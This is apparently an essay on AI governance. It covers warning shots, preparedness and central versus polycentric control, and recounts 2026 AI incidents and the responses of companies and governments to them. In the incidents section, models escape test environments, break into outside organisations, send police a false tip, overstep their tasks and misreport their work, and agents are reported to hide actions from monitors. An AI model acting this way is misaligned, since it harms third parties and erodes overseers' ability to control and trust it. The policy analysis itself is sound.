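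*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which favours an immediate halt to frontier development, sets out eight tests for a useful warning. The event must be likely, come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. People must also blame AI, turn against its further development and have a suitable response available. If an event had an independent 80 per cent chance of passing each test, it would have a 17 per cent chance of passing all eight. The chance of a useful warning is probably higher, because an event that passes one test is more likely to pass others and could do some good without passing them all.

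A pandemic started with AI's help might fail the test of blame. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and showing that AI had helped design a virus would be harder still. People might also want more AI, to develop treatments. Cyberattacks are easier to trace, but the public doesn't necessarily notice the most significant ones. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. The less sophisticated attack on the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the United States, and became far better known.

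### Ambiguous, late or misused warnings

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster is a warning only to people who already understand what it would mean. Suppose an incident is three times as likely to happen if AI is very dangerous as if it isn't. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that AI is very dangerous should now put it at 75 per cent, but someone who began at 5 per cent should rise only to about 14 per cent. The same event has widened the gap between them from 45 to 61 percentage points. Since the least worried developer can keep everyone racing, the race could continue unchanged after an ambiguous incident.

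People also need to know what went wrong. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced its probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts this with AI developers, who usually can't explain exactly why a model misbehaved and instead retrain it until it misbehaves less often. Even a government determined to act might not know what to require, although it could still order developers to stop.

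The clearest evidence might arrive too late. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that catching a capable model trying to defeat its security measures and escape would be convincing. But it adds that by the time a model could do this, it might already have caused a catastrophe in some other way. Less capable models give earlier warnings, but these are easier to dismiss.

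A company could also use a disaster to argue for faster AI development. If terrorists made a biological weapon with AI, developers could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself. An article in Lawfare argues that OpenAI used the Hugging Face breach to its advantage, because warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its capabilities. The article does not suggest that OpenAI staged the breach.

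COVID-19 is a strong counterexample to the idea that a large enough shock must produce a sensible response. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) pointed to governments' weak efforts to prevent the next pandemic. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that in August 2025 laboratories could still make viruses more dangerous with few restrictions, even though some experts thought a laboratory accident might have started the last pandemic. A government might do better with AI if its leaders listened to different advisers, but the response to COVID-19 gives little reason for confidence that it would.

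*Warning shots*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that politicians don't need a catastrophe to act on AI. They could usually wait for a disaster before regulating other industries because their own lives weren't at risk. An AI catastrophe could kill them too, so once they understood this, they would treat it like the threat of war. The post notes that governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. But those that grasped it early set out to build them, and the test ban came only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. A reader objected that most people change their minds about such things through vivid experience, and recommended realistic fictional scenarios as a substitute.

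### Preparing before the shock

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) oppose strict AI rules for now because governments have been bad at predicting technology. They want governments to spend heavily on preparation instead, since it takes years to recruit experts, arrange secure testing and design lawful powers. They recommend that developers report to the government on their most advanced models, that auditors check those reports and that the law protect employees who reveal serious risks.

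How much preparation helps depends on timing. Suppose a catastrophe can be prevented only within the next four years, and a warning is equally likely to come at any point in that period. A government needs three years to build its capacity and another six months to act. If it starts building after the warning, it will succeed only if the warning comes in the first six months, which has a 12.5 per cent chance. If it starts building now, it will succeed if the warning comes in the first three and a half years, which has an 87.5 per cent chance.

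A rule prepared in advance can become outdated, however. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency update the definition of which models a law covers without a new law.

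*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests planning around what a government must be able to do, because it can't know which crisis will come. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not allow for COVID-19 spreading through people without symptoms. For AI, a government could imagine a model copying itself onto rented computers, then ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge and what legal power that agency would have to shut the computers down.

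Their pilot covered concentration of power, loss of control, biological threats and cyberattacks, with eight scenarios planned for each. The researchers judged that in most cases a government could not use the necessary capability in time unless it had prepared. Existing institutions could help more with biological and cyber crises than with the other two. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, so lacking just one could make the whole response fail. These results are very tentative, since the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities it had identified and at most two ratings supported each result. But mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the strategies they compared, which suggests that a government could start with these two before deciding which risks it fears most.

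A government can also change the fallback in advance. Winter and Bullock favour conditional rules, which take effect when a defined event occurs. Suppose a law passed in quiet times would set the policy at 4 after a serious incident, unless the legislature chose something else. In the agenda-setter example, the most anyone could then get through the legislature would be 6, rather than the 10 possible with a fallback of 0. The public would have some protection at once, and whoever arrived first with a draft would have less power to exploit the emergency. The trigger is difficult to write, however. If it is too sensitive, a false alarm will restrict harmless work, and if it requires proof that AI caused the harm, companies can delay the rule by disputing the cause.

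## What the AI incidents of 2026 led companies and governments to do

AI developers reported most of the incidents of 2026 themselves, so nobody had to prove that AI had caused them. That makes the incidents a fair test of whether a shock settles decisions that years of argument had left open.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off their usual safeguards because it expected them to stay inside a closed test environment. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face and four other services that Fortune (2026) does not name. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that two models took part and that the main one was an unreleased research model. OpenAI said the models were trying to complete the test. Its investigation found that its training might have accidentally reinforced some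 of the behaviour.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, and Meta and Google disclosed breaches too. In the Australian Medicare case, an experimental OpenAI model got into a health system database (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). In October, Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

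### Responses from July to December

| Date | Response | Who decided | Stated reason | How long it lasted | Did it bind others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI stops frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using internet tools | OpenAI | Hugging Face breach | Some work resumed quickly; much was still on hold on 18 August | No |
| 23 July | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Need for a way to shut down dangerous systems | Still in committee in late November | Only if it becomes law |
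| Announced 18 August | OpenAI pauses some training | OpenAI | The breach, and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | No |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic suspends outside cyber evaluations and some training | Anthropic | Alignment and security work | Several weeks for the training | No |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | OpenAI | An agent reached the internet during training | 11 days, by OpenAI's count | No |
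| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | The model exceeded its instructions and misreported its work | For good, but a successor came out on 17 November | No |
| 4 October | Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force | Trump | To follow up the White House Accord | Still active in December | No stated power to enforce the Accord |
| 14 October | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic | FTC | Possible breaches of consumer protection law | No end date | Both must hand over documents |
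| Announced 23 October | OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access | OpenAI | Safeguards are not yet good enough | Still in force on 18 November | No |
| By 4 December | Super Intelligence Force tells frontier developers to hire outside auditors | The Force | The Accord calls for such auditors | Deadline of 31 December | Yes in form, but the Accord is voluntary |

### OpenAI's August pause

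OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately halted research in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could safely resume. For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

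OpenAI continued much of its research during the pause, including smaller training runs and evaluations. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached its highest recorded level in mid-August. That figure doesn't measure the size of the experiments, so the pause could still have held back the most expensive work.

OpenAI paused its largest planned run, which was for later versions of Astra, until 28 August. It restarted the run after putting new security requirements in place, and released Astra itself six days later.

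The new monitoring may have cost OpenAI more than the two-week pause did. Automated systems now monitor what models do during training and evaluation. OpenAI estimates that these systems need about 20 per cent as much computing power as the training and evaluation themselves, so a fixed budget pays for about 17 per cent less of that work. The expense continues for as long as OpenAI keeps the monitors running.

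### The September pause and a cancelled model

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, another OpenAI research model escaped its training environment. It was supposed to train offline but used a configuration error to reach the internet and a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitors alerted staff after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

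Under a rule OpenAI had published in August, when a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the rule covered this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allows. The monitors worked, but the August hardening had not closed the gap that the model used.

On 25 September OpenAI announced that it was pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to its statement in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI counted from the incident, and the restart came six days after the announcement.

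OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. It had already cut most of those systems' internet connections but kept some for purposes such as logging. The agents found flaws in almost every service that remained, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and decided to train frontier models without live internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate. It hasn't explained what would count as adequate, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out.

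OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The delay was twice as long as the pause itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint between rivals depends on how quickly each sees what the other is doing. A developer willing to stay paused until OpenAI restarted could have waited three weeks too long, unless it heard about the restart privately.

OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that escaped in September. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. It sometimes went beyond its task without asking, and it did not always tell users accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

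OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new Astra, depending on when in October the cancelled one would have come out. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that OpenAI rated the new model critical for cybersecurity. The replacement was also the first public OpenAI model to be rated high for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters in response.

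### What other developers did

Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into real organisations during evaluations. Stopping such tests removed an immediate danger, but it also meant outsiders would learn less about what the models could do. Anthropic later brought in METR's evaluators and delayed its next pretraining run.

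Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Google, xAI and DeepSeek do not appear to have announced a comparable pause after the July breach. The incidents therefore did not lead companies to pause together, even those that had suffered similar failures.

### Inquiries, a task force and no new law

The US government investigated AI developers but imposed few limits on them. The FTC issued subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, demanding records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also plans to question senior executives under oath. It can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, so it could punish a developer that misled customers about its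 safeguards. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should pay for harm caused by hacks that start in tests they ordered. That would make careless testing more expensive without giving anyone the power to approve a test beforehand.

Ferguson also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the group has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play, which gives it until the beginning of February 2027. It will also review how companies report breaches and hacks by AI. Clayton's priorities seem close to Trump's, as he told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

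Trump signed one executive order on AI around this time, on 29 September, the day of the Accord. It required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and it gave developers no new duties.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. By mid-September, senators had three AI bills, including a safety bill from Hawley and a kill switch bill from John Kennedy, but no vote was scheduled on any of them, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

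The House's AI Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) shows that the bill might not have applied to the breach. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July breach began in a structured test, with an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models reached someone else's computers, but the unreleased model would still fall outside the bill. The model that escaped in September would too, unless OpenAI was already offering it to others.

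*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three stronger bills under consideration by early December: a draft called the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, developers must be treating the voluntary early access that Trump set up in June as something close to a licence.

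None of these bills will become law easily. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But the party will have 56 senators, four fewer than it needs to end debate on most bills and 11 fewer than it would need to override a veto from Trump. Who should investigate is also in dispute, as some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI committee that would take over part of their work.

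AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang about an alleged affair with a suspected Chinese spy and the risk that advanced chips had reached Beijing. These congressional hearings drew the most attention in the first days of December, and they came sooner than a public hearing on a general rule for the industry.

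### Which steps the incidents caused

A step that follows an incident may have had another cause. An earlier plan or rule might have led to it anyway, and the person who took it may give a different reason. The clearest direct results of the incidents are OpenAI's halt in July and its pause in September. Both came within days, and each time OpenAI stopped the kind of work that had gone wrong. The move to offline training was also a direct result, but it took two incidents. OpenAI reduced training's connections to the internet after the first and removed them only after the second.

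OpenAI had some evidence of the problem before July, weeks before its models broke into another company, but the pauses it has described all came after the break-in. This also suggests that having to explain the break-in to the victim and the public changed the company's behavior more than knowing about the risk did.

It is harder to tell how much the breach caused OpenAI's slowdown in August, because OpenAI cited both the breach and the evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved in the breach. The Preparedness Framework already required stronger safeguards for a critical model, so OpenAI would have had to hold back some Astra work even if its agents had never breached Hugging Face. The two-week training pause was more a result of the breach, since OpenAI later wrote that it paused to harden its training systems after the incident.

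GPT-6.1 Astra might have failed its tests in a quieter year. But in August OpenAI had promised to demand stronger evidence that models behave as intended, and it cancelled this one three days after announcing its second pause. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been very hard to defend that week. The decision also had a commercial side. Customers who give an agent long tasks with little supervision have good reason to avoid one that misreports its work, so in this case safety and sales pointed the same way. (Jain did mention a trade-off, because a model that is more persistent with difficult tasks can also be more likely to overstep.)

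Counting every official action after July would overstate the response to the incidents, because some had other causes. Axios reported in September that the FTC's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach, though the subpoenas' questions about safety incidents suggest that later events shaped it. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, but their case concerned young people's safety and mental health on ChatGPT.

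The Super Intelligence Force seems to have come mainly from the White House's own plans. Trump linked it to the Accord in the post announcing it, which Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that he had already spoken of a task force in September. The incidents most plausibly explain one part of the Force's work, its review of how companies report AI hacks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's pretraining delay.

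Congress was also working on frontier AI legislation before the incidents. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state rules for three years. Hashim and colleagues call the three bills' acceptance of stricter state laws "a remarkable shift". The incidents may have changed what politicians would accept, but the election may have too, and no evidence separates their effects. Voters were worried about AI for many reasons, including data centres, which are unrelated to escaped agents.

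### How much the pauses prove

The optimistic reading is that companies can stop themselves. OpenAI interrupted its most advanced work twice in about two months and cancelled a model weeks before launch, though no law, court order or agreement with its rivals required it to. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described OpenAI's August slowdown as what may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk. OpenAI also made some changes permanent, or at least indefinite. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public.

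This is evidence that a developer can stop voluntarily despite competition. But the race models don't imply that a developer would ignore danger to itself. An agent that breaks into other companies exposes its developer to lawsuits, subpoenas and a loss of trust, and one that can escape its test environment may damage the developer's own systems. OpenAI therefore faced much of the risk of carrying on, so these incidents are weak evidence about whether a company would stop solely because of the danger to others.

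Sceptics can point out that OpenAI's two training pauses took up only 25 of the 136 days between its disclosure of the breach and 4 December, and that it released two versions of Astra in the same period. OpenAI also decided what the pauses covered and when it was safe to resume. Outside evaluators had less say. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported in October that a pilot review had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

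OpenAI has not quantified how much its September pause hurt it competitively, and it complained of that harm while arguing for shared standards that would prevent it in future. The harm cannot have been ruinous, since Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that, by OpenAI's account, its new model had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work.

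The timing of the second escape is the sceptics' strongest point. OpenAI had ended its August pause because it thought its training systems were secure enough, and within weeks the second escape showed that they were not. The mistake may have been honest, and an outside body might have made it too. But OpenAI was judging its own work while a rival was selling competing models, and each extra week of checking gave that rival an advantage.

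On balance, the incidents support a limited version of the optimistic reading. A developer will stop for a few weeks when its own systems have visibly failed and its engineers can repair the fault. No company had to give up its competitive position to stop, and none stopped because a rival's model had failed. Offline training, the most lasting change to how OpenAI trains its models, also seems to slow its research very little, since the company says training and most evaluation do not need the live internet.

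## Whether a central authority would decide better

OpenAI decided for itself when its training systems were safe enough to restart, while its rivals were selling competing models. A central authority would have no customers to lose by waiting. It could weigh the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone and set something like Gan's common rule. It could bind the least worried developer, whose low estimate of the danger can keep all the others racing. It could also inspect every data centre, so that developers didn't have to trust each other's word.

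### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, and states can't reliably solve their most serious coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable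 to be confident that it is false.

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. A published AI model that could guide anyone through making a pandemic virus would pose a similar problem. Reducing the number of people who want to cause mass death would help little. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range (one to ten, ten to a hundred, and so on) equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers would lower the chance of devastation by only about 5 percentage points (log₁₀ 2 divided by 6).

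Other black balls would give powerful actors a reason to take terrible risks. Bostrom imagines the leaders of the Manhattan Project learning that a test had a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that settling the question would take ten years. They might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Harm can also build up from many small acts that each benefit whoever does them, as with greenhouse gas emissions. The gradual delegation of work to AI has the same structure.

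Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need extremely effective policing and global governance that could make states cooperate when civilisation was at stake. For the worst cases, he describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI analyses the recordings as they arrive. He considers the drawbacks of such powers serious and well known, says almost nothing about them, and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them.

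While dangerous models need large data centres, an authority over AI could begin by monitoring chips, which is much less intrusive than monitoring people. Once such a model's weights are public, the authority would have to monitor everyone with suitable hardware. Bostrom doubts that governments can safely wait for a danger to become obvious, since decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament.

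In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) called the extreme form of central authority a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could leave most decisions to the people under it. A body that only licensed AI would be much weaker, because states would keep their armies. But if power came to depend mainly on advanced AI, whoever controlled all of it could become a singleton, whatever the body's founding treaty allowed.

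### One body's mistakes

When a single country adopts a ruinous policy, its people can emigrate, other countries can overtake it and reformers can point to better examples abroad. Bostrom notes that a bad singleton would face none of these pressures and that good enough surveillance might let it last forever.

Whether one decision-maker does better than several depends largely on whether people can undo the mistakes. Suppose five countries each try a different rule for AI in hospitals, and each rule has an independent 50 per cent chance of working. There is a 97 per cent chance that at least one rule works and the other countries can copy it, compared with 50 per cent for a single authority that tries one rule. For an irreversible release, a single authority does better because it has only one chance to make the mistake. With several developers, the most optimistic one decides for everyone,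 a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. This favours an authority that decides on a few irreversible acts and leaves other matters to countries and companies.

The companies that a central authority regulates might also capture it. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which routes, admitted no new major carrier in the 40 years after its creation in 1938. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, lists lower costs and better coordination among the advantages of centralisation, but notes that decentralised institutions may be less prone to capture. A developer shut out by one country's regulator could move to another country, but moving would not help a developer shut out by a world authority.

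Sole control of the most capable AI could also help someone seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that people planning a coup have needed help from others, who could refuse. AI systems could replace many of those helpers. The systems might be openly loyal to one leader, or someone might secretly build in such a loyalty. A small group might also have exclusive access to AI that could plan a coup or hack an army's computers.

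An authority with a monopoly on frontier AI would, by design, give its leaders exclusive access to it. But a company or government that won the race could gain the same monopoly with fewer outside checks. Decentralised development therefore protects against a coup only as long as no one has a large lead.

### What the centre can know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy efficiently, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Much of it is local, soon out of date or hard to put into words. An AI regulator would face a similar problem, since the engineers who train a model know things about it that they may never write down.

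Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI could weaken Hayek's objection. Their basic model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in a chain. How much effort a manager puts into learning the business depends partly on who owns the café. Let λ be the number of times more valuable the manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α the share of its ordinary value that the manager could get without headquarters. Central ownership gives the manager a stronger incentive when

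λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, for example, central ownership is better once coordination makes effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. But this assumes that headquarters can use what the managers know. When only the managers can hold that knowledge, local ownership is better, as Hayek concluded.

AI can record and transfer knowledge that used to stay in people's heads, which makes the first result relevant again. It also lets headquarters process more information. With *N* managers and a headquarters that can handle only *K* of their businesses, central ownership is better whenever

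λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

For 100 managers and an α of 0.2, λ must exceed about 6.0 if headquarters can handle 20 businesses, but only 1.2 if it can handle all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite early signs of centralisation in American retailing, where the four largest firms' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. That trend began long before current AI, so it is only indirect evidence of how AI will affect centralisation.

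Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that AI systems often do badly in rare situations with little data. These situations would matter most to a regulator of AI, because when a model first fails in a new way, there are no earlier cases to learn from. Their formal model measures economic output and leaves out the abuse of power, although they warn separately that economic centralisation could concentrate political power. If AI lets a central body understand more, it may also let that body control more, so the danger of a coup becomes more serious as Hayek's objection weakens.

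### Shared rules without a single ruler

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations without handing control to a central government. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 let villagers graze only as many cows on the common pasture as they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check this, and the official who fined offenders kept half the money.

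Ostrom identified eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to meet. Frontier AI meets only some of them.

| Ostrom's condition | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Few frontier developers, but anyone can use published weights |
| Rules that suit local conditions | The EU, China and US states write their own |
| Users help to change the rules | Developers do; most people who share the danger have little say |
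| Monitors who are users or answer to them | METR works inside Anthropic; the US and China have no equivalent |
| Penalties that rise with repeated offences | Some fines exist, but they can't reverse a catastrophe |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Rival developers and states have no dedicated forum |
| Governments let users organise themselves | US competition law may forbid a joint slowdown |
| Layers of organisation for large systems | State, national and EU rules, with nothing binding above them |

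Ostrom's work supports polycentric governance, in which many independent centres of decision take account of one another. Countries could learn from each other's rules, and some could keep people in charge of work that others handed over to AI. But polycentric governance is much weaker against irreversible acts. A village can warn a farmer who grazes one cow too many, but a warning after the first offence with a dangerous model might come too late. Villagers also suffer directly when they ruin their pasture, whereas most of the harm from an AI developer's mistake could fall on outsiders.

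### Clubs, licences, inspectors and joint projects

A small club of states could set common limits for its developers and withhold advanced chips from countries that refused to join. Amodei's proposal that democracies coordinate first would create something similar. Such a club would reduce racing between companies in member states, but it could increase distrust if China were not a member.

A national licensing body, which several of the 2026 proposals in Congress would create in some form, could set binding rules for every developer in its country. It would stop domestic companies from competing by cutting back on safety and from releasing a dangerous model on their own judgment. It could slow the drift towards control by AI only if it also regulated how companies use AI.

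A national authority could not control foreign developers. Aviation has partly solved this problem, and Schiff describes its safety system as one of the most consistent and best enforced. A UN agency sets common standards, each country licenses its own airlines, and countries can refuse entry to unsafe foreign ones. The threat of refusal works because a plane has to land, but a foreign AI model can cross a border as a file, and training it may be dangerous even if no one exports it.

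An international inspectorate would help most with distrust between states. The nearest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Before the Gulf War of 1991, its inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, partly because they concentrated on sites that Iraq had declared. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Inspectors can reassure two states that would each slow AI development if the other did, but they can't persuade a state that prefers to race to slow down.

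In a joint project, member states would build the most advanced AI together and close or limit competing projects. Their scientists would see the same work, and a single body would decide what to release. CERN, the European physics laboratory, shows that countries can share expensive research, but its members did not have to give up a military advantage to join. A joint project would also concentrate power more than the other arrangements.

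| Arrangement | Racing | Lone action | Distrust | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polycentric governance | Reduces it where rivals can watch and penalise each other | Leaves most of it | Reduces it slowly, through repeated dealings | Lets some places keep people in charge, but competition continues |
| Club of states | Reduces it among members | Reduces it among members | May worsen it with outsiders | Helps only if members also limit the use of AI |
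| National licensing body | Reduces it within one country | Reduces it within one country | Leaves it | Helps only if licences cover use |
| International inspectorate | Helps if both sides prefer to pace | Leaves it | Reduces it where inspectors can see | Leaves it |
| Joint project | Ends it among members that close rival projects | Replaces several decision-makers with one | Reduces it among members | Leaves it |

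A national licensing body and an international inspectorate would complement each other well. The licensing body could restrain a country's companies, and the inspectors could assure other countries that it was doing so. Together they would still do little about drift, and they would depend on both major powers wanting restraint.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

After the Second World War, when only the United States had atomic weapons, many officials and scientists thought the weapons needed an international authority. In March 1946, a group of experts advising the State Department proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Zaidi and Dafoe explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that the authority would have spread its plants among countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the system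 collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised version on 14 June. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for the Authority to have the sole right to research atomic explosives, because it had to know more than anyone else to recognise cheating. If the Authority alone could lawfully run dangerous plants, inspectors who found one run by anyone else would know it was illegal.

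The Soviet government had good reason to object to the order of steps in Baruch's plan. Baruch wanted to start with a survey of raw materials, which would have revealed Soviet secrets. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after an adequate system of control was working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have abandoned the process early without losing much. Five days after Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order, in which countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. The United States would then have given up its advantage before it could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

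A simple calculation shows why the order mattered. Suppose complete control is worth 3 to each side. The Soviet Union loses 2 if it reveals its secrets and the United States then withdraws, and the United States loses 5 if it disarms and the Soviet Union cheats. The Soviet Union will go first only if it thinks the chance that the United States will follow through is above 40 per cent, or 2/(2+3). For the United States to go first, the chance must be above 62.5 per cent, or 5/(5+3). If the two sides exchange a quarter of their concessions at a time, and each can stop after one betrayal, these figures fall to about 14 and 29 per cent. Some concessions are hard to divide, though, since a government can't hide a uranium mine again after revealing it.

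The other dispute was over punishment. Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto action against a violator. Gromyko wanted to keep the veto and leave penalties to each country's own laws. According to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*, delegates privately called Baruch's clause "unrealistic". On 30 December the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report that included the ban on vetoes, according to a newspaper story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote showed how isolated the Soviet Union might be if such an authority decided by majority. Yet Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably mattered little in practice, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war.

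Better terms might not have saved the plan. By the middle of 1946, the US government had lost hope in it, and both sides were negotiating partly for propaganda. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union already had its own bomb project and tested a weapon in August 1949.

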